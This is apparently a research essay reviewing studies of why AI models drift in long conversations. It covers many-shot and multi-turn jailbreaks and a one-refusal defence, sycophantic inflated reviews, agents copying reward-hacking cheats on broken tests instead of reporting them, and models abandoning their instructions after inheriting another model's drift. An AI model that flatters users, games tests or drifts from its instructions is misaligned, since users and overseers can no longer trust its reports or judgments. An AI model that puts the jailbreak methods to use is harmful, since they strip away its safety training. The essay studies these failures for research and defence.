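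The prior against slightly generous reviews is probably much weaker than the prior against harmful answers. With b = −2 and the other numbers unchanged, the crossover comes after only four examples.

### When the record is mixed

Real conversations also contain refusals and candid reviews, and the counting rule covers these too. If the assistant has made C concessions and R refusals, the hypothesis that it gives in loses R units, and the hypothesis that it holds firm loses C. The difference is C − R, so each refusal cancels one concession. With the discount, the evidence becomes

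γN^(−α) · (C − R), where N = C + R

With the earlier numbers, 36 inflated reviews raise the probability of another to 50%. Adding 12 candid reviews to the record lowers the evidence from 6 to about 3.5 and the probability to 7%. With 36 of each, the probability returns to its prior value. This puts numbers on the prediction that consistency matters, but Bigelow and colleagues did not test that prediction, because every example in their contexts showed the target behaviour.

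The rule would also explain why 20 refusals had so little effect against 205 harmful answers in Anthropic's test, but it doesn't account for the order of the replies.

### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that matched the personality was "yes" for half of each set and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't succeed by always giving the same answer. They used 25 context lengths from 0 to 128 examples and 33 strengths of push, with 100 random contexts for each combination.

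They fitted *a*, *b*, γ and α to the average probabilities at some strengths of push, then used these values to predict the results at the other strengths. The table gives the correlations between predictions and results.

| Model | Probability of the behaviour | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The experiments also confirmed that pushes and examples combine as the formula predicts. A push towards the behaviour shifted the whole curve towards fewer examples, and a push away shifted it towards more. This is the most impressive part of the evidence because the formula had to fit two very different ways of changing a model's behaviour with the same four numbers.

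The formula also worked on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98, although that model took up the personalities after only a few examples. The correlation was lower (0.87) for personality traits that models already lean towards. It was 0.96 on a task unrelated to personality, in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, negative and neutral financial news. The models needed many more examples to learn the swapped labels.

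These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The held-out data came from the same behaviours at new strengths of push, and a curve with four adjustable numbers can fit many smooth S-shapes. The experimenters also chose behaviours that they expected models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples.

The paper states several limits of its own:

- It considers only two competing behaviours and one way of computing the push.
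- Very strong pushes drive the answers towards 50% whatever the context, so the linear assumption fails there.
- Pushes usually work in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, they had no clear effect.
- The formula fits averages better than individual responses.

The last point may explain why the formula fits Anthropic's figures for deception less well. With α below 1, each doubling of the number of examples should add more to the log-odds than the previous doubling. But in Claude 2.0, the four doublings from 8 to 128 examples added about 1.7, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6. If different requests have different priors, they cross over at different points, and averaging them stretches the S-curve. The fit may also be worse because the answers were long texts rather than a choice between "yes" and "no".

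Another difficulty is that the derivation starts from a power law but doesn't end with one. In the worked example with b = −6, the NLL falls from 0.69 at 36 examples to 0.0025 at 144, where the probability is 99.8%. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor would only halve the NLL, giving a probability of 71%. Measurements well past the crossover point could therefore distinguish the two curves.

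Like copying, the formula can't explain why the praise in the story example keeps rising, because it only describes a switch from candid to generous.

### Earlier versions of the Bayesian account

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. They trained small models on artificial text from a mixture of random processes. To predict such text well, a model has to infer which process produced it, and demonstrations can provide clues for the same inference.

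Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to safety. They describe a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component with a small weight *w* and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − w. If each sentence of ill-behaved text provides at least β units of evidence on average, they prove that some text can bring out the bad behaviour with a length, in sentences, of

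(1/β) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where ε sets how closely the model must match the ill-behaved component. The logarithm is the important part. Reducing *w* from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the part of the length that depends on *w*. Training that makes a behaviour rarer therefore delays the problem, and only *w* = 0 would prevent it under their assumptions.

Their theory also covers conversations. An aligned model's early replies will probably be well-behaved, and each one adds evidence for the good component. The user then needs more text to outweigh that evidence than they would in a single message. Opposing evidence cancels in the same way in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, but here the model itself produces the counterevidence.

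In tests on Llama 2 13B chat, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/w)/β was about 3, and the model's behaviour did change after roughly three sentences. They could not extract an ill-behaved component from the model, so they used a separately fine-tuned version as a stand-in. Each sentence seemed to provide about five times as much evidence in the chat model as in its base version. They suggest, as an open conjecture, that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would mean that it changes the strength of the evidence as well as the prior.

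Arora and colleagues turned the Bayesian account into a curve that they could compare with its rivals. In their version, the log-odds grow in proportion to the number of examples, without the discount, and a separate parameter sets how much each example counts. They fitted this law, two power laws and a logistic curve in log n to seven post-trained models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The typical errors, relative to the average probability, were nearly the same:

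| Formula | Average error |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.163 |
| Bounded power law | 0.164 |
| Power law | 0.168 |

Most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. On small models trained on artificial text, the Bayesian law best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%. But Arora and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, since other formulas fit equally well.

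The result also leaves unsettled how fast evidence grows. Under the Bayesian law it grows linearly, while under the later formula its growth slows. If α were exactly 1, as in the toy model, the sum behind the discount would grow like log N, which would give the logistic curve. All three produce an S-shape, and the existing data don't clearly favour one.

Arora and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that post-training lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour but did not stop the model from learning it in context. But the fitted parameter for how much each example counts also changed, falling by more than half on three personality tests and more than doubling on harmful requests. These values are hard to interpret alone because the probabilities they combine with changed too. It seems safe to say that post-training left the behaviour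 learnable, but not that it changed only the prior.

### In-context learning as temporary fine-tuning

A different theory compares reading examples to training on them. The simplest case shows why this is plausible. Take a linear model that predicts y = Wx, with all its weights at zero, and train it for one step on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) to reduce its squared error. With step size η, the new weights are

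W = η · Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ

and the prediction for a new input *x* is

Wx = η · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention head without softmax can compute the same sum, with *x* as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value. It would produce a trained model's output without any change to its weights.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, use this idea to explain many-shot jailbreaking. They tracked the final hidden state of a fixed harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as they added harmful examples before it. With one example, the state lay among those of harmful requests, which the models normally refuse. It moved steadily away with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 it lay entirely on the side of benign requests. They interpret this drift as the effect of temporary, harmful fine-tuning.

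The steady movement is informative, but it doesn't favour fine-tuning over the Bayesian account, in which examples also move the model along a direction. The mathematical argument has gaps too. Part of it rewrites the context's effect on an MLP layer as a change to that layer's weights. Let A be the layer's input without the context and ΔA the change that the context makes. Then

W(A + ΔA) = (W + ΔW)A, where ΔW = (WΔA)Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

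This equation is true for any context, even one from which the model learns nothing. The context acts like fine-tuning only if the implied weight change also points in the direction that training on the same examples would produce, which the experiments do not measure. Another formula in the paper averages the effects of the N examples, so it doesn't explain why adding examples makes the effect stronger.

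The practical result is more striking. Chen, Zhang and colleagues added one fixed demonstration after the user's request, consisting of a question about getting around security checks and a short refusal. On HarmBench requests, harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63.5% to 4.2%, and those from Qwen2.5-7B from 39.5% to 3.5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro started at about 10% and fell to between 4 and 5%. The defence held up to 256 harmful examples in the models they tested at that length. (The paper is inconsistent about the undefended rates. Its main table gives them for 32 examples, but the text puts Llama's 63.5% at 64 examples and has Qwen rising from 22% to 39.5% between 32 and 256.)

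The added refusal had little effect on harmless requests. Llama wrongly refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts in one test, up from 9.0%, and its scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

The refusal's position made a large difference. Llama gave harmful answers 58% of the time when the refusal was at the start of the context, 42.5% when it was in the middle, and 4.2% when it came after the request. The 20 refusals in Anthropic's experiment may have had so little effect partly because they came first.

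It also shows that the Bayesian formula is incomplete. The formula counts examples, so it predicts that one refusal against 32 harmful answers should hardly matter, wherever it appears. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training makes models especially responsive to refusals. That would explain why a refusal can have a strong effect, but not why the same refusal has a much weaker effect at the start.

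In these models, attention brings in information only from the same or earlier positions, so text that comes after a request can't change how the model represents it. Their account of the defence, in which the refusal moves the request's internal representation back towards the harmful region, therefore can't be quite right either. The refusal must act later, where the reply begins, and the model may simply be continuing the most recent exchange.

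In ordinary conversation, nothing comes between the user's request and the assistant's reply, so the nearest equivalent to the closing refusal is the assistant's previous answer. If recency matters as much there, one candid review just before a new story could undo more of the drift than the count of past concessions suggests, and one inflated review could do more damage than several earlier ones.

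## When the examples are the model's own earlier answers

In many-shot experiments, the experimenter writes the whole history, whereas in a real conversation the model writes its own replies. Even a long argument produces perhaps five or ten concessions rather than 200, with refusals and candid replies in between. Each concession also often goes slightly further than the last, as when "strong" became "nearly publishable" in the story example.

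A short, mixed record of earlier answers adds little evidence for any pattern, which counts against the drift hypothesis. But the hypothesis may gain support from the model writing its own replies, because each reply becomes part of the evidence for the next, whereas planted examples stay the same whatever the model does.

### The feedback loop

Suppose, for illustration, that the model's log-odds of giving way start at −3, rise by 1 with each concession and fall by 1 with each refusal. This is the Bayesian formula without its discount for later examples.

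| Record so far | Log-odds | Chance of giving way next |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal | −4 | 2% |
| Nothing | −3 | 5% |
| One concession | −2 | 12% |
| Two concessions | −1 | 27% |
| Three concessions | 0 | 50% |
| Four concessions | 1 | 73% |

Each reply makes another of the same kind more likely. If the user keeps making equally demanding requests, the assistant eventually settles into either always giving in or always refusing. The chance that it will settle into giving in is 0.09% at the start, and rises to 1.8% after one concession, 15% after two, and 50% after three.

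The first concession raises the chance of the next one from 5% to 12%, but it raises the chance of a lasting habit of conceding about twentyfold. Later replies usually matter less because earlier ones have already shifted the log-odds far in one direction. After five refusals the log-odds are −8, and a concession then raises the chance of another only from 0.03% to 0.09%.

With these numbers, the loop rarely starts by itself. Something else has to produce the first concessions, such as pressure from the user or a milder request. If the log-odds for a mild request start at −1, the assistant gives way 27% of the time, and that concession then counts as evidence when a stronger request follows. This could explain why concessions escalate, if giving way on something small does make the assistant more likely to give way on something larger.

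The illustration gives every past reply the same weight, so early replies matter more only because they influence the replies that follow. But in many-shot tests, a refusal had far more effect when it came last, which suggests that recent replies have more direct influence. These two effects work against each other, and only experiments can show which is larger.

### Errors that lead to more errors

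The clearest evidence that models condition on their own record comes from Sinha and colleagues, who planted errors in that record during a running-sum task and found that models then made more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. The prompt assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each word in a list, the user names one word per turn, and the model adds that word's number to the total. The task is deliberately easy, and all but the smallest models nearly always got the first turn right.

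The totals keep changing, so an induction head can't produce the later mistakes just by copying an earlier wrong answer. The models seem to pick up a general tendency to get things wrong, which Sinha and colleagues compare to drifting towards a personality that makes errors.

Larger models were better at keeping a running sum, but they were still susceptible to self-conditioning. With an error-free history, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link between self-conditioning and in-context learning, since both could come from producing the most likely continuation of the context, which larger models do better.

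Models that reason before answering were the exception. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to succeed at tasks rather than continue text. Another possible reason is that the software removes earlier reasoning from the context, so the model reasons from scratch on each turn. The reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected did not refer to earlier answers.

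Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. This is consistent with the training explanation but can't separate it from the other one, because the models stopped reasoning altogether when the experimenters removed the earlier reasoning from their histories. Reasoning may also help less with drift than with arithmetic, because a model can recalculate a sum from scratch but can't calculate the right amount of praise for a story.

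Self-conditioning may be common outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failures by AI agents and judged that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistance, 33% on WebShop, a shopping simulation, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. These are rough estimates, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it still lacks the information it needs.

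Wan and colleagues improved agents' average scores by having software periodically clear all but the latest round of their history. Over eight tasks, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 64.6 to 71.1. But clearing the history removes the environment's messages along with the model's replies, so the gain can't be attributed to removing the replies alone.

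### Editing only the assistant's replies

The most direct test changes only the assistant's messages in a conversation. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. They used 627 tasks, including mathematics, programming and summarising.

Li and colleagues first compared giving a model the whole task in one message with revealing it piece by piece over several turns. On a scale from 0 to 1, spreading the task out lowered the models' average scores by 0.14 to 0.22. They then replaced every assistant reply before the last in the finished conversations with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the final reply again.

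Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the score by an average of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041), about a seventh of the average loss from spreading the task out. The average combines large effects in opposite directions, since scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that involved choosing function calls and fell by 0.13 on programming. Four of the models improved, but DeepSeek's score fell by 0.15.

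Removing a model's earlier replies can do harm, since its past work is often useful. On pass/fail tasks, removing them turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

On 264 of the conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated the word "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The score rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short replacement, so shorter context does not explain the gain. This is good evidence that the content of earlier replies matters.

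Next they replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where spreading the task over several turns had hurt performance, and let the model rewrite everything that followed. This is a nearly ideal test of whether early turns matter most, because a changed reply can affect all the later ones, as in the feedback loop. Early edits helped slightly more, but the correlation between a reply's position and the effect of replacing it was only −0.14. The number of turns between the edit and the final request made almost no difference. So the experiment gives little support to the idea that early turns matter most, or to a simple rule that the latest turns do.

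In 64% of these conversations, at least one of the edits improved the final score. Chance probably accounts for part of this. The researchers selected conversations that went badly and tried about six edits on each, so some would have improved on a second attempt anyway. When they reran 60 of the most influential edits twice, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

Li and colleagues did not find a single mechanism inside Qwen3-14B. Edits that improved the result changed the model's later internal states more than edits that didn't, at least when they compared edits within the same conversation or gave each task equal weight. But how strongly the model attended to a reply did not show whether that reply mattered. If attention heads simply copied from the most influential replies, we might expect a clearer difference in attention.

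*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar edit to real chats. A second model checked for cases in which GPT-5.2 wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply, such as an invented fact or code that no longer applied. It flagged 104 of 729 replies, and 59 of the 150 conversations had at least one flagged reply. Most often, GPT-5.2 had stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply although the user had asked for something else.

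The researchers then replaced the earlier assistant replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the judge no longer flagged any of the 96 cases they retested. This is unsurprising, because a model can hardly carry over an invented fact from a reply that no longer contains it. But the test does rule out the possibility that context length alone produces the same errors.

In one retest, GPT-5.2 apologised that its earlier replies had been "unrelated garbage text", although the experimenters had inserted that text. A model can apparently mistake planted replies for its own.

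Changing the history can also alter a model's next step without improving the final result. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) studied models stuck in a loop while revising a draft. Removing the earlier drafts and feedback while keeping the current ones raised the rate of immediate escape from the loop by 42 percentage points for a Llama model and 49 for a GLM model. In a small follow-up with GLM, escapes rose from 10% to 67%, but the share of drafts that eventually succeeded never exceeded 5%. For some other combinations of model and task, removing the history made escape less likely.

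These experiments measured whether answers were correct, not whether an assistant gives in to pressure. An earlier wrong answer can mislead a model by giving it false information as well as by setting an example. Replaying fixed user messages also leaves out part of the feedback loop, because a real user who gets a concession may ask for more.

### Taking over a record of drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tests giving in more closely. In its stock-trading simulation, a model manages a fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urge it to consider the environment. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its instructions over 30 steps. The newer models hardly drifted under the same pressure.

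Then the newer models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash now generally drifted further from the instructions. The pressure alone had barely affected them, so the inherited history must have caused this. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

But that history included a portfolio as well as a record of behaviour. In a related test, where the instructions changed the goal partway through, several models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares they had inherited. That looks more like leaving an existing situation alone than imitating past decisions. The effect was also much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the models had to put a queue of patients in order and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over.

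Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier actions affect what it does next. They had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched to the new goal. Some models can therefore give more weight to their earlier behaviour than to their current instructions, even when that behaviour was proper at the time.

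### Changes in belief and in action

Models can also shift their opinions during a conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* asked models to choose between opposing positions, gave them an activity, then asked again. It measured their actions separately, through a task in which each choice implied a position.

Two of the activities were meant to change the model's mind. In one, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question. In the other, one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, in the version shown here by presenting relevant information. The remaining two activities were not meant to change the model's mind. The model either read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched a political topic itself. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed.

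| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
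| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Deliberate attempts to persuade a model generally had larger effects, but the questions also differed, so persuasion may not fully explain the difference. GPT-5's stated beliefs changed more than its actions, while Claude's actions changed more than its stated beliefs.

When the researchers varied the persuasion from two to ten rounds, the models' stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. An experimenter who only asked for opinions might therefore conclude too soon that a model had stopped drifting.

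The reading results are hard to explain by the model's own replies alone. A model that only reads a book has made no concessions to copy, yet Grok 4 changed 27% of its stated beliefs after reading. Learning specific facts doesn't fully explain this either, because blanking out the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the shift. In the debates, the model both wrote replies and read its opponent's arguments, so those results don't separate the effects of the two.

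### Learning to give way or seeing the request differently

When an assistant eventually agrees to something it would normally refuse, it may have learned from its earlier concessions that this assistant complies. Or the conversation may have changed how it interprets the request, which no longer seems harmful.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied five conversations that escalated gradually and ended in a harmful answer. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it with extra protection against harmful output. They trained a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless exchanges using the model's internal activations, then applied it to the same final answer while varying how much of the preceding conversation they left in the model's context.

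The classifier generally labelled less of the answer as harmful when the context included more of the conversation. The models' internal representations of the same words were also closer to those of harmless words.

This seems to favour the explanation that the model reads the request differently, but in-context learning could produce the same result. In the many-shot experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, planted harmful examples also moved the model's representation of a harmful request towards the region of harmless ones. Learning from examples may work by changing how the model represents the request, in which case the two explanations describe the same process.

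Bullwinkel and colleagues also hid the model's earlier replies from the final answer. In some conversations, this made the answer look more harmful again, so the replies had contributed to the shift. In others it changed little, and they suspect that the user's messages were mainly responsible. Presenting the whole earlier conversation as the user's text made almost no difference, which suggests that the models did not treat their own replies differently from user text.

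Five conversations are too few to estimate how often each pattern occurs. The classifier was trained only on single exchanges, so its scores may also reflect features of long conversations other than harmlessness.

A better way to distinguish between the explanations would be to follow the escalation with a harmful request on an unrelated topic. A model that had learned to comply in general should be more likely to agree to this request. If only its reading of the original topic had changed, it should still refuse.

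### When one example is enough

The argument so far assumes that concessions have to accumulate, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that a single example can trigger reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents could also open a record of their teammates' work.

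The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated, by the number of teammates' cheats that the record showed as accepted.

| Model | No cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

For GPT-4.1, the first cheat raised the log-odds of cheating by about 4.1, while the next two together added only about 0.9. The Bayesian formula can fit this pattern if the first example provides a great deal of evidence and later ones are largely redundant, but then the number of examples matters much less than the evidence from the first.

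Vaid considers two things an accepted cheat could give other agents, permission to cheat and a method for doing it. In a separate test, 30 of 68 agents who had seen no example cheated after reading a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did. The teammate's code could also provide a method because it shows how to pass a test that no honest solution can. Showing single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

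Marking a cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat still demonstrates a method and shows what other agents do, which may be why so many agents copied it. Since the rejection did have some effect, a theory that only counts examples is incomplete.

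This may be relevant to ordinary conversations, where a user who responds to an inflated review with delight in effect marks it as accepted. One concession that the user warmly thanks the model for could then influence the next reply more than several that the user ignores. An experimenter could test this by keeping the concessions the same and changing only the user's reactions.

A single example of an accepted cheat sways most models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen one. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. Post-training can apparently make a model resist such an example, at least for this kind of cheating.

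All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, but only 72 of 84 did when it presented the same cheat as their own earlier attempt. Nam and colleagues found the reverse for opinions, where a view planted as the assistant's own reply had more influence than one attributed to the user. Who appears to have written an example probably matters, but not in the same way for every task.

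Who actually wrote the example may matter more. In another comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats written by real agents, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats written by the experimenters. If the same is true of concessions, experiments with artificial examples could underestimate how much a model's own replies influence it.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself. But that conversation contained the teammate's cheat and, in most cases, the agent's own. Removing the agent's first answer while keeping the teammate's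 would show how much of the effect came from the agent's own example.

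## Examples to continue versus text to read

Most of the agents in Vaid's experiments had read a teammate's cheat before they cheated. Reading about bad behaviour may be enough to bring it out, or a model may have to take what it reads as an example of how to behave. The drift hypothesis depends on the second possibility. If exposure alone were enough, an assistant that had read a dozen gushing newspaper reviews would flatter the author of the next story as readily as one that had written a dozen gushing reviews itself.

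An ordinary conversation can't separate these explanations, because the assistant's past concessions are both text in the context and a record of its behaviour. An experimenter can separate them by presenting the same words in different ways.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the spread of a narrow bad behaviour to unrelated questions. Researchers first saw it in a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, which also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Even in fine-tuning, the presentation of the training data affects this spread. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of training data but kept the content, for instance by rewriting advice as code, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

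Afonin and colleagues found that examples in the context can have a similar effect without changing the weights. But their prompts contained harmful answers and ended with an empty slot for the next answer, so the model was both exposed to harmful text and prompted to continue it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) aimed to separate these two factors in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*.

### The same eight answers in two framings

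Liu and colleagues took eight harmful answers, all of them either reckless financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They presented these answers in two ways:

- As demonstrations, each answer followed the question that had prompted it, and the text ended with an open slot for the model's own answer.
- As documents, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts for the model to consult, without the questions.

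The model then answered one of 64 questions, many of them about its values, its wishes or everyday problems. Liu and colleagues repeated this with ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject, which gave 640 responses per framing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if

coherence ≥ 50 and alignment < 30

Incoherent responses counted toward the total but never as misaligned, so a framing that only confused the model would not score highly. The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

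| Subject of the examples | Demonstrations | Documents | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |

The gap was positive for all 20 sets of answers. In one comparison, a user felt isolated after moving abroad. With demonstrations in its context, Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. When the same answers appeared as excerpts instead, it recommended learning a few useful phrases and getting to know people.

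Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, so misaligned answers to them might only reflect the subject of the examples. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 questions that did not. With demonstrations, 28.6% and 31.4% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% with documents. Human raters who did not know the framing found similar gaps in a sample of 320 responses.

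### Harmful content and a cue to continue

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, including the question-and-answer layout and the heading above the text. Liu and colleagues varied these features separately, using the same set of financial answers.

| How the answers appeared | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
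| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Log, with a request to continue its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue their style | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout alone had almost no effect. Even the log had little effect until the prompt asked the model to continue the log's style. The model gave more misaligned responses when shown documents with that request than when shown demonstrations without it.

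A request to continue might also make answers worse no matter what the model is continuing. To test this, Liu and colleagues wrote safe versions of the documents, matched in length to within two words, and used the 35 unrelated questions.

| Content and framing | Finance | Extreme sports |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, neutral | 0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful, request to continue | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe, neutral | 0% | 0% |
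| Safe, request to continue | 0% | 0% |

The model therefore became misaligned only when given both harmful content and a cue to continue it. At least for this model and these questions, this counts against any account in which bad text corrupts the model simply by accumulating in the context.

### Real turns and tool output

In the experiments so far, the examples were part of a single message, but a drifting assistant's concessions are separate turns, which the chat software marks as the assistant's own. Liu and colleagues tested this format too, putting the harmful answers in real assistant turns, each after the user's question. In another version, they presented the same answers as the output of a tool, a program that the assistant can call for information. They also varied whether the last user message asked the model to continue the earlier pattern.

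The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses, first without that request and then with it. Each percentage is based on 105 responses to a new set of 35 questions, which Liu and colleagues chose because they tend to bring out character traits.

| Model and subject | Assistant turns | Tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8 / 52.4 | 0 / 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0 / 45.7 | 1.0 / 45.7 |
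| Grok 4.1, finance | 0 / 35.2 | 0 / 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0 / 19.0 | 0 / 1.9 |

Gemini followed the request about equally in both formats, while Grok followed it mainly when the answers appeared to be the assistant's own. To measure how much the role matters, Liu and colleagues subtracted the rise with tool output from the rise with assistant turns. The difference was close to zero for Gemini, but about 34 points for Grok in finance and 17 in sports. The Grok result is large but uncertain, because it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

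The more important result for drift is that the assistant turns had little effect without a request, never producing more than 4.8% misaligned responses. On the same 35 questions, Gemini gave 53 to 68% misaligned responses when the demonstrations were written out in a prompt with an open slot at the end. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues did not design the two experiments as a pair, but the difference is too large to ignore. The model may treat an unfinished series of examples as a task, which is to fill in the next answer. In a chat, it already has the task of answering the user.

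The low figures for ordinary chat history seem sound. A human rater checked 16 Gemini and Grok responses to histories that contained no request and found none misaligned. The high figures are probably underestimates, because the rater judged all 11 sampled Gemini responses after a request to be misaligned, but Claude had flagged only two of them.

The harmful answers in the assistant's turns were planted rather than written by the model. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some leading models can detect when someone has planted text in their earlier turns, which is another reason planted histories may understate drift.

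Message roles also affect whether a model objects to a mistake. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the claim, word for word, as a message from the user, a tool or the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, repeating the claim in at least one of these roles significantly raised the share of responses that explicitly rejected it, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when it also appeared as a stored memory.

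An assistant might likewise leave its own inflated verdict unchallenged but object to the same verdict from someone else. However, the external version added a second copy of the claim, closer to the end of the context, so repetition and position may explain part of the difference. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so a failure to object does not prove that the model relied on it.

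### A system message that reclassifies the text

Chat models usually give more weight to the system message, which carries the developer's instructions, than to the user's messages. Liu and colleagues used a system message to tell Gemini that the block of harmful answers was untrusted evidence. The user's message asked the model to continue the pattern, and was the same with and without this system message.

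Without the system message, 40 to 56% of responses were misaligned, depending on the subject and the wording of the request. With it, none of the 105 responses in each of the four comparisons were misaligned. The harmful answers were still in the context, so their presence alone can't have caused the misalignment.

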